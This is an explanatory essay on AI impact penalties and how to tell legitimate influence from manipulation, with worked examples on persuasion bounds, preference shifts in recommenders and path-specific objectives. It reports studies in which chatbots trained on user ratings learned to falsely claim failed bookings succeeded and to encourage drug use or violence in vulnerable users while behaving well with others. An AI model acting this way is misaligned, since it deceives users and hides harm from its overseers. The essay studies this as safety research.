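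The drawback is that the total blame can exceed the damage. The manager could have reduced the damage from 4 to 1 by keeping the branch open, so her blame is 3, and with the AI's 4 the total is 7. That would be a serious fault in a rule for splitting a bill or apportioning damages in court. But an impact penalty applies only to the AI and doesn't reduce the manager's responsibility. It therefore doesn't need the main advantage of the Shapley value, which is that the shares add up to the damage.

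### Charging for influence without charging for free choices

Penalizing the AI for the whole effect brings back Turner's trade-off between restricting people and steering them, because the penalty includes choices that people make freely and for good reasons. If the notice had been an accurate warning that the building was unsafe, the manager's decision to close would still have counted against the AI. An AI under this penalty has a reason to withhold information that people would want to act on.

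Excluding the effects that occur through people's responses would remove that reason, but it would also exempt almost everything an advisory AI does, including deception.

A compromise would be to penalize the AI for only a fraction $w$ of the people's part of the effect. In the shelf example, the penalty for asking Hugh would be $6w$, so the AI would still gain from asking whenever $w$ was below 5/6. Setting $w$ low for free choices and high for manipulation would require a separate way to tell them apart. The decomposition doesn't provide one, so Turner's gunpoint problem remains, because a coerced closure and a freely chosen one can have the same agent-specific effect.

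Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest taking into account what an agent could have foreseen. They say the clinician in the sepsis case might reasonably have failed to predict how the AI would respond, and would then bear 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. This is a sensible way to judge a clinician afterwards, but if it were used to penalize an AI, the AI would be penalized less for knowing less about how people respond.

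The total effect is therefore the safer starting point for a penalty, and the decomposition is more useful for informing an overseer than for reducing the penalty. The bank's owners could use it to see how much of the predicted damage depends on the manager's response when deciding whether to approve the notice.

An exemption for people's choices would be less dangerous if it also applied to the reward. If the AI got no reward for a shelf that Hugh cleared, it would have no reason to ask him, even with no penalty for the vase. *Path-specific objectives* use this idea by excluding effects through chosen causal paths from the AI's objective. But an AI that got no reward through other people's actions would also have no reason to give useful advice.

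## Can anyone know what a person would have done anyway?

Any penalty for persuading someone depends on an estimate of what that person would have done otherwise. Chance makes this difficult to estimate even in simple cases. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a human who walks into a room where an AI is standing idle and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The AI should not interfere when the human is going to knock over the vase, and it should avoid breaking the vase itself the rest of the time. Their proof that an inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere holds only in deterministic worlds, so it doesn't cover this case.

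Suppose the measure counts only losses, and a whole vase counts as 1. On average, the world without the AI contains 0.9 of a vase, which is wrong for every visit because the vase ends up either whole or broken. The AI can then be penalized for doing nothing, as it could when Ana was undecided about the archive. If it lets the human break the vase, the penalty is 0.9, which gives it a reason to catch the vase. Using one randomly chosen possible visit as the baseline hardly helps, because nine times out of ten the vase will be whole in that visit even though the human has just broken the real one.

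The right comparison keeps the chance factors fixed. If a loose shoelace made the human stumble on this visit, the shoelace has to be loose in the imagined history too.

| | Human would have broken the vase | Human would not have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing, average baseline | 0.9 | 0 |
| AI does nothing, chance factors fixed | 0 | 0 |
| AI breaks the vase, average baseline | 0.9 | 0.9 |
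| AI breaks the vase, chance factors fixed | 0 | 1 |

It is easy to know what a person would have done anyway in a simulation. A program generates its chance events from a starting number called a random seed, so a second run with the same seed repeats the same events, such as a person stumbling. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation, since nobody can rerun real events.

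Averages are still good enough for some purposes. An AI considering whether to break the vase before the human arrives can expect to do damage of 0.9, which equals the average of the two penalties in the bottom row ($0.1\times0+0.9\times1$). Averages are not enough when we assess one particular visit afterward, or when an action helps in some cases and hurts in others and we count only the harm.

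### Four kinds of people

Persuasion raises the same problem. Suppose the AI sends its message about old archives to many people like Ana, and the message raises the share who destroy their archives from 30% to 50%. A large randomized trial could establish both figures without showing whether the message changed what Ana did.

In principle, each person belongs to one of four groups on the day the message arrives. Some destroy the archive either way ($A$), and some never do ($N$). Some destroy it only if the AI persuades them ($P$), and some only if the AI leaves them alone, because the message puts them off ($D$). If the letters stand for each group's share of everyone, then

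$$A+P=0.5,\qquad A+D=0.3.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $P-D=0.2$. Since $D$ can't be negative, $P$ is at least 0.2. It is at most 0.5, because the persuaded all act after getting the message, and only half of the people who get it act. So the persuaded are between 20% and 50% of everyone, and between 40% and 100% of those who acted after the message.

| Share of everyone | If the message deters nobody | If it deters as many as possible |
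|---|---|---|
| Act either way | 30% | 0% |
| Never act | 50% | 20% |
| Act only if persuaded | 20% | 50% |
| Act only if left alone | 0% | 30% |

Both columns would produce exactly the same trial results. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general rule. If a share $p$ of people act with the message and a share $q$ act without it,

$$\max\{0,\;p-q\}\;\le\;P\;\le\;\min\{p,\;1-q\}.$$

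They also showed that narrowing these bounds requires more data or assumptions. The ratio $P/p$ is the *probability of necessity*, the chance that someone who acted after the message would not have acted without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk, since the ratio must then be above one half. The AI's message raises the rate by only two thirds, so the AI would not be held responsible under that rule, even though its message may have caused every act that followed it.

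How much this uncertainty matters depends on the penalty. If each destroyed archive counts as 1, sending one message does expected damage of 0.2 in both columns, so a penalty on that average can be calculated without knowing who belongs to which group. A penalty that compares histories person by person can't. It averages 0.2 per message in the first column and 0.5 in the second if it counts only extra losses, or 0.2 and 0.8 if it also counts archives that survive because of the message. Once Ana has destroyed her archive, the AI's penalty for that loss under the inaction baseline should be between 0.4 and 1.

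If the message deters nobody, $D$ is 0 and the range narrows to a single value, so the persuaded are exactly 20% of everyone and 40% of those who acted. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, call this assumption "no backlash". If the assumption is false, the same two figures are still lower bounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues made a similar assumption when they ranked people's possible actions.

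Assuming no backlash seems reasonable for a simple reminder, but less so for anything that might annoy people. In one well-known study, daycare centers introduced fines for parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, counts this result among the counter-intuitive cases in a collection of policies whose effects researchers have measured.

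More information about people can narrow the range without any assumption about backlash. Suppose half of the people already disliked their archives. The message raises the rate of destruction from 60% to 95% in that half, and from 0% to 5% in the other. The overall rates are still 30% and 50%. But applying the bounds to each half separately shows that the message persuaded 35% to 40% of the first half and 5% of the second, which is between 20% and 22.5% of everyone. The bounds get narrower as researchers get better at predicting who would act without a message.

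Tian and Pearl show that records of what people do when they choose for themselves can also help. Suppose 100 people can each read the message or ignore it. Fifty read it, and 40 of them destroy their archives. Fifty ignore it, and 5 of them destroy theirs. A separate trial shows that 30 of the 100 would destroy their archives if nobody saw the message. Five of those 30 are people who ignored it, so the other 25 are readers. The message therefore persuaded at least 15 readers, the difference between the 40 who acted and the 25 who would have acted without it. It persuaded at most 25, because only 25 readers would otherwise have kept their archives. That is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the readers who acted.

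### Equal averages and unequal harm

An average can also hide a difference that people care about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients recover, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure survive anyway. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all those who receive it, would have survived untreated.

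Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action $a$ by comparing it with a default action $\bar a$ while holding the chance factors fixed:

$$h=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\;U_{\bar a}-U_a\}\bigr].$$

Here $U_a$ is how well off the person is after action $a$. The formula has the same form as a losses-only impact penalty, but it measures the person's welfare instead of the AI's options. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped, and benefit minus harm always equals the average effect. The average effect is $0.3-0=0.3$ for treatment 1 and $0.4-0.1=0.3$ for treatment 2.

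In another example, Alice puts $80 into the stock market and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she gets. An assistant penalized for all variation in her return would never choose that trade. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant shrinks or cancels her investment, because the penalty counts ordinary market losses as the assistant's doing. It acts like the AI that catches the vase to avoid a penalty for the visitor's clumsiness. An assistant penalized only for harm compares each outcome with what the same market would have given Alice anyway. By this comparison, the trade does no harm, but multiplying her stake by 20 could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

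The two columns of the earlier table can differ in the same way. Suppose the message instead recommends a medical check-up, and the share of people who go rises from 30% to 50%. In the first column, nobody misses a check-up because of the message, while in the second, 30% of people would have gone without the message but stay at home because of it.

Outcome statistics can't distinguish the two treatments, so Richens and colleagues rely on a causal model that specifies how each patient would respond to each option. For persuasion, the AI would probably have to supply this model, and its overseers would want to check it. They couldn't do that just by watching what the AI does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proved that nobody can work out from an AI's behavior alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be.

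### What persuasion trials have measured

Researchers can measure default behavior in groups by choosing at random whom to persuade. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) describes two trials in which AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, without revealing that this was the aim. People in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) also used neutral chats as the control. Three experiments measured opinions on a 100-point scale, and a fourth measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children.

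| Outcome | Sample | Effect compared with a neutral chat | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition, first trial | 8,000 | +12.8 percentage points | no follow-up reported |
| Signing a petition, second trial | 9,950 | +19.7 percentage points | no follow-up reported |
| Agreement with a political position | 2,782 who answered again later | +12.9 points | +1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
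| Donation out of £1 | 2,888 | +21.3 pence | none detectable after about 4.5 months |

Signing is a yes-or-no act, so the bounds apply directly. The second trial suggests that at least 19.7% of the people who had the persuasive conversation signed because of it. The true share is higher if the conversation also stopped some people from signing who otherwise would have. Shifts in opinion are harder to interpret, because a 12.9-point average shift could mean that everybody moved a little or that a minority changed sides.

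People's opinions were a poor guide to whether the AI had changed what they did. Its effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, who might seem the most likely to sign anyway. Changes in opinion were no better a guide. In the second trial, which compared eight persuasion strategies, those that shifted opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign.

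What "anyway" means also depends on the control group. Everyone in the petition trials, including the control group, received an invitation to sign. The control group therefore shows how many people sign when asked, which is probably more than would have found the petition by themselves. If an AI seeks people out and asks them to sign, this comparison leaves out the effect of asking.

In the donation trial, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than a neutral chat but only 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did. If the charity would have used canvassers without the AI, the smaller figure is the right one. The second product lowered the library AI's penalty for throwing out the ledgers in the same way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses a third baseline, a fixed AI-written message, and reports that a conversation with an AI shifted opinions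 by only 2.9 to 3.6 points more.

Fading opinions would also affect the penalty. About ten months after the conversations, people's opinions were close to what the control group's results suggest they would have been anyway. With an inaction baseline, most of the penalty would disappear over those months, while a rollout that treated the new opinions as permanent would penalize the AI too heavily at the start. Lasting changes in what people want are a harder case, and a signature or donation remains even if the opinion behind it fades.

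### Simulating the person

A language model could simulate Ana twice, once with the message and once without it, and someone could compare the results. The best evidence for this idea concerns groups. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. If the error were always a factor of two, a designer could correct for it by halving the penalty weight.

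The size of the error doesn't seem very regular. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes varied from model to model. Newer models can be very good at predicting direction. In Yanjie He's collection of 40 real policies, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 96.3% of the time, while three other models scored between 68% and 80%. But the test used published and fairly prominent findings, and an impact penalty needs the size of an effect that nobody has studied yet.

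LLMs can simulate people's answers realistically and still estimate the effects of an intervention poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate beliefs and behavior. The simulated answers were almost as close to people's real answers as the predictions of simple statistical models, but the errors in the estimated effects were about twice as large.

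Showing the language models examples from similar real people made individual answers more accurate but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For climate-friendly action, one model's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The simulated people also acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.39 in one model's simulation before any special prompting, compared with 0.11 among the real participants. Li and Ji used small models since overtaken by newer ones, so the errors may have shrunk. Their warning about validation still applies, because a designer who checks only whether simulated people give realistic answers could choose a simulator that badly misestimates the AI's influence.

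Errors in simulating people can grow when people respond to one another. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people each choose 0 or 1, then choose again, hoping to match. The first person always repeats their earlier choice. If the second person sees that choice, a human copies it, but a simulated person does the opposite. Both humans and simulated people still choose each option half the time, so checking individual behavior would not reveal the error. But showing the choice raises the humans' rate of matching from 50% to 100% and lowers the simulated people's rate from 50% to 0%.

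Zheng and colleagues also built 30 simulations of classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 for getting the direction of effects right when it judged what would happen, and 0.453 when simulated people acted out the experiment. The paired runs shared a random seed for their starting conditions, but the language models' outputs still varied randomly between runs, so chance was only partly fixed even in a simulation.

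A penalty for influencing Ana requires simulating Ana in particular. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large test of "digital twins", which are language models given detailed information about real individuals. The twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented at only 0.20 on average, and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal details. In an earlier, more encouraging study of more than 1,000 people, twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. But predicting a survey answer is easier than predicting how the same person would respond to an argument they never heard.

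Simulated people may also give in too easily. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that if a simulated customer stops resisting under sales pressure, an AI that trains on it will learn tactics that real customers ignore or punish. Of the four groups, such a simulation leaves out the deterred people, so it would support the no-backlash assumption even if that assumption were false.

Better models could narrow the bounds. If a model could predict with near certainty whether each person would destroy the archive without the message, almost everyone who was predicted to spare it but destroyed it after reading the message would belong to the persuaded group. Researchers can test such predictions on people who never get the message. But as long as the predictions remain uncertain, no trial can directly confirm how a simulator sorts people into the four groups. A simulator in which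 the message deters nobody and another in which it deters 30% of people would both match the real rates of 30% and 50%.

### When few people are left untouched

Trials and tests of simulators both need people the AI hasn't influenced, and such people are becoming harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. Someone in a control group may have heard the same argument from the same AI a few days earlier.

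Suppose 60% of the control group have already heard the AI's argument against archives, and hearing it again makes no difference. Then $0.4\times30\%+0.6\times50\%=42\%$ of the control group destroy their archives, and the measured effect is 8 percentage points instead of 20. If everyone had already heard it, the measured effect would be 0, even though the AI would have raised the rate of destruction by 20 points.

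Such a trial measures what one more message does in a world the AI has already changed, which is the comparison the stepwise baseline makes. The inaction baseline requires the 30% figure from a world without the AI, but eventually everyone lives in a world the AI has changed. People who refuse to use AI are a poor comparison group, because they probably differ from everyone else in other ways that affect what they do.

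One solution is to introduce the AI in different places at different times. Jun and Lee apply their method to a Chinese school curriculum that reached some provinces before others. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in places still waiting for the AI to estimate what would have happened without it in places that already have it. Suppose the share of people who destroy their archives rises from 30% to 50% in a region that gets the AI, and from 28% to 34% in a region that doesn't have it yet. If the share in the first region would also have risen by 6 points without the AI, its default rate is 36% and the AI's effect is 14 points. At least 28% of the people who destroyed their archives there (14 of every 50) therefore did so because of the AI.

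This comparison assumes that the two regions would have changed in the same way without the AI, which nobody can observe once one of them has it. It also assumes that the AI's effects don't spread from one region to the other. If people in the first region pass the AI's arguments on to friends in the second, the estimate will be too low. The comparison is no longer possible once every region has the AI.

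Even a perfect trial would average away the effects of the small changes in timing that running an AI causes. Someone who waits a few seconds longer for an answer might catch a later bus, meet a different person and have different children. If the chance factors are held fixed, the world where the AI acted and the world where it did nothing would eventually contain different people, so almost any action would count as having an enormous impact. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did for the capricious voter, removes such effects as long as nobody can foresee which way they will go. But an AI that can predict more than the model used for its penalty could pursue a goal through a series of small delays, and the measure would treat the result as chance.

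## What if the AI changes what people want?

When Ana destroyed her archive, the AI had changed her mind about that one object, but not her general tastes and loyalties. An AI that deals with someone every day might change those too. The person would then make choices that suit their new preferences without further prompting, and those choices would look like their own.

An impact measure can detect a change in what people want only if its model includes their preferences in the state of the world. In the earlier examples, people's dispositions were part of the transition rule, which the AI couldn't alter.

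Suppose Noor uses a reading app and picks a history book on 80% of evenings. On day 1, the app's AI shows her a run of thrillers, and from then on she picks history on 30% of evenings. The deviation measure is the difference in the share of evenings on which she picks history, and the penalty applies on each of 100 days, with $\beta=1$ and no rollouts.

| Baseline | Noor would have kept her old taste | Noor would have switched by herself on day 41 |
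|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 50 |
| Inaction | 50 | 20 |
| Stepwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison includes Noor's new taste from day 2, so the AI loses 0.5 points only once. If it gains an extra 0.02 points a day from thrillers, those gains outweigh the loss after 25 days. Under the inaction baseline, it would lose a net 0.48 points a day for as long as her taste differed from what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

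But under the inaction baseline, Noor's new taste never stops counting as an impact unless she would have acquired it anyway. The AI could lower its penalty by turning her against thrillers again, even if she had come to love them. An AI that had helped a smoker lose the craving for cigarettes would likewise have a reason to bring the craving back.

### Removing the reason to change people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the AI's reason for changing what people want, rather than penalizing the change. The designer marks some facts as *delicate*, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and that deliberately interfering with them could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since even ranking them might be unethical.

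The AI then scores each possible action $a$ in three steps. It picks a default action $\bar a$ and forecasts how the delicate facts would develop after it, which gives $Z_{\bar a}$. Next, it forecasts what $a$ would do to everything else, while the delicate facts follow the first forecast. Finally, it adds up the task reward $U$ in this mixed history:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\bigr].$$

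An action can't raise its score by changing a delicate fact, because the history used to score it leaves that change out. Mixed histories were also used to divide an effect between an AI and the people who responded to it, but here they determine what the AI tries to achieve.

In a small test world, an AI earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The AI can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and then takes the short path.

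If the person's position is delicate, the person stays on the short path in the scoring history whatever the AI does. That path therefore stays blocked, and the best available score is 1, for taking the long path. Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents with a reward that subtracts 11 points for pushing. The ordinary agent got −1 and the path-specific agent got 1.

The path-specific agent still reacts to what has already happened. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. It averaged 0.9 under the corrected reward. Farquhar and colleagues think people would often want an AI to adapt in this way. However, an agent with no incentive to control the person's position also has no incentive to pull the person out. Such an agent, if it accidentally turned a user into a compulsive gambler, would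 go on to serve the gambler's tastes.

### An experiment with preferences and loyalty

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in an existing simulation of a content recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each click earns the recommender 1 point and increases that user type's loyalty, meaning how likely it is to return. Users also become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst, which favors recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

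The researchers marked preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they considered it fair to win users by serving them well. They tried three ways of filling in the preferences for the scoring history. The first kept the original preferences, the second simulated how preferences would develop under a random recommender, and the third assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

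In 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the one with the random recommender did slightly better than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate as before. Loyalty changed about as much as it had without the method, as intended.

The method removed the recommender's incentive to change what people want, but their preferences still drifted. In this simulation, an accurate recommender strengthens people's tastes by showing them more of what they already like. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

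The method is therefore safe only if accidental effects on the delicate facts are unlikely to be bad, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They don't know how to prove that a system has it. They worry about a case where the content that best matches a person's present views also happens to radicalize that person. A recommender would show that content just to get clicks, even with no incentive to radicalize anyone. An impact penalty on preferences would count that change, so the two methods cover different failures.

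Path-specific objectives also share a difficulty with the methods for dividing an effect, because experiments can't determine them beyond a single step.

### Comparing people with who they would have become

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalize changes in users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates each user's preferences and simulates how they would change under an undeployed recommender.

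Carroll and colleagues use *natural preference shifts* as their baseline, meaning the changes that would happen without the system's influence. Ideally, these would be the shifts of a user who could look through all the available content unaided. Nobody can do that, so they use a recommender that shows random items instead.

They represent an item and a person's preferences as lists of numbers, $x_t$ and $u_t$, whose product $x_t\cdot u_t$ is the item's value to that person. If $u_0$ stands for the person's initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ for the natural ones, the penalized recommender maximizes the total of

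$$x_t\cdot u_t\;+\;x_t\cdot u_0\;+\;x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}.$$

A thriller therefore scores well only if it appeals to all three versions of Noor: as she was, as she is and as she would have become. The table gives results for simulated users and recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

| Preferences used to value the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
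| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the value to users' current preferences, which is the quantity an ordinary recommender maximizes, by about 30%. But it made the recommendations far more acceptable by users' earlier preferences. A shortsighted recommender without a penalty had a sum of 9.69, so planning ahead had made the unwanted shifts worse.

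The penalized system was trained on that sum, so its high total partly reflects its training. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on the network's imitation of the users, then tried it on the original simulated users. It still scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized system trained the same way. But the researchers designed this simulated world so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and real people's tastes may change in more complicated ways.

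A random feed is also a doubtful stand-in for no influence, because random recommendations changed people in the loyalty experiment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists other possibilities, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Each would imply different natural changes in Noor. The paper also points out that natural changes can be bad, since people might have become more polarized without the system. Treating those changes as the safe reference is a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical choice.

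### Which version of the person should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds changing preferences into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A person's state of mind $\theta$ covers their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. The paper defines influence by applying the inaction baseline to the person's mind. The AI influences someone if the probability distribution over their sequence of states of mind differs from what it would be if the AI always did nothing.

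In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob values doing nothing at 10 per step and conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who values conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing for a step, he reverts to ordinary Bob. The totals over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, are as follows.

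| Whose preferences judge every step | AI always shows conspiracy theories | AI always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at that moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | −300 | 30 |

An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment converts him, because his later enthusiasm as a believer outweighs the initial −100. If only his final opinion counts, a single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile, since the converted Bob rates it 100. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

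Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it wouldn't if he started as a believer. The AI would then keep him a believer, and convert him back if he recovered by chance. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the AI avoids this, because a believer recovers if the AI leaves him alone.

Neither of these references stops all unwanted influence. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. An AI that serves the ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once he is a poet, he values every further step at −10.

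Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious one allows a course of action only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates that course at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. They conclude that each of the eight either permits influence people wouldn't want or can be too cautious to be useful.

### The same numbers with a different story

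The next example replaces Bob with Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energized her, she values being nudged at 100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want it.

Every number and transition in Diana's case matches Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only these numbers and transitions can produce both results. A baseline doesn't help either, because the AI changes both people by the same amount compared with doing nothing.

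Turner's two cases with Hugh pose a similar problem. Hugh breaks the vase at gunpoint in one and for his own reasons in the other. If the vase would have survived without the AI in both cases, the inaction baseline penalizes its loss equally.

Turner doubts that such cases can be told apart without value judgements. The comparison of Bob and Diana supports this doubt, but only for tests that use only the information in the model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description could separate the two stories. A designer could record whether the AI had threatened anyone, which would settle the gunpoint case. Deciding that threats matter is also a value judgement, but hardly anyone would dispute it. Diana's case is harder because people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether to respect her wish to be left alone.

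### Intent, secrecy and approval

Researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The main proposed criteria are whether the AI intended the change, whether it hid its influence, and whether the person approves.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that an AI intends something if it acts by reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve an objective. This definition distinguishes the gunpoint case from one in which Hugh's reaction surprises the AI, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching, because software that chooses the order of maths exercises also plans to change what pupils believe. A path-specific objective doesn't distinguish them either. If the designer marked pupils' beliefs as delicate, the software would gain nothing by teaching the pupils.

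Intent is also hard to establish in a machine. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, but finds the question more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers. A test for intent would still miss a recommender that radicalizes people as a side effect of maximizing clicks.

Many definitions of manipulation rely on secrecy instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often conceals the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in judgement. A test for secrecy alone would catch an AI that quietly rearranged Noor's feed to change her taste, but it would miss the gun in Hugh's case, which isn't hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would call that coercion, because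 Hugh knows about the influence and doesn't agree to it.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt-tripping as another counterexample. Someone can see exactly what a chatbot is doing when it says it will be lonely if they leave, and still give in. Secrecy can also be harmless. A pupil may not know why the software set one exercise before another, and few people understand how any modern AI chooses its words. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is also unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

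Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change seems to respect their own judgement, but the change may itself have caused their approval. Hugh would presumably object to the gun, and a pupil might be glad of the lessons, but Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for this problem, in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes.

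Approval is even less trustworthy when an AI learns to obtain it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the chatbots learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and rated the answer well. In therapy-style conversations, they learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who welcomed it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the chatbots learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else, so average approval would have hidden the harm. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

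Asking people beforehand what they want avoids this problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month. A pupil could likewise ask for help learning to enjoy maths. But people can't always judge in advance what would be good for them. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned.

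Designers could require the person's approval both before and after the change. This would block Bob's conversion and allow the maths lessons. It would also allow the nudge to Diana if she were first asked on a morning when she is full of energy, but not if she were first asked while tired.

### A human tutor as the baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine several of these ideas into limits on how an AI may change people. One limit compares a person's preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

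$$\Delta(t)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for preferences alone, and $d$ measures distance. The AI must keep $\Delta(t)$ below a maximum at every step and the total across steps below a fixed budget. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational AI, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor.

Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would be 4 out of 10 without lessons, 6 with a human tutor and 6.5 with the AI. The AI has raised the pupil's interest by 2.5 points compared with no lessons, but by only 0.5 compared with the tutor. The tutor is a good baseline because people already accept what tutors do. A sales chatbot might also differ little from a pushy human salesman, but that would not show that its influence was legitimate. Choosing a baseline therefore requires a judgement about which influence is acceptable.

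The formula also compares averages, so it can miss large changes in opposite directions. If an AI were equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme, the average could stay in the middle and $\Delta(t)$ would be 0.

Two of their other limits don't depend on a baseline. One requires that people, judging by their final preferences, don't regret what happened, and the converted Bob would meet it. The other forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, which would rule out converting Bob with false theories. It might also rule out keeping you off a plane by telling you about real crashes, an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, if the stories made you overestimate the danger. It would still allow a guilt trip that contains no factual error.

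*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, argues that evaluators must not only detect influence but also ask whose interests it serves. Kanwal and Tran reach a similar conclusion about baselines. They accept that a no-intervention baseline can limit manipulation but find it inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction. An AI might then need to change what someone wants to protect their ability to choose, and a person would have to decide when that was justified.
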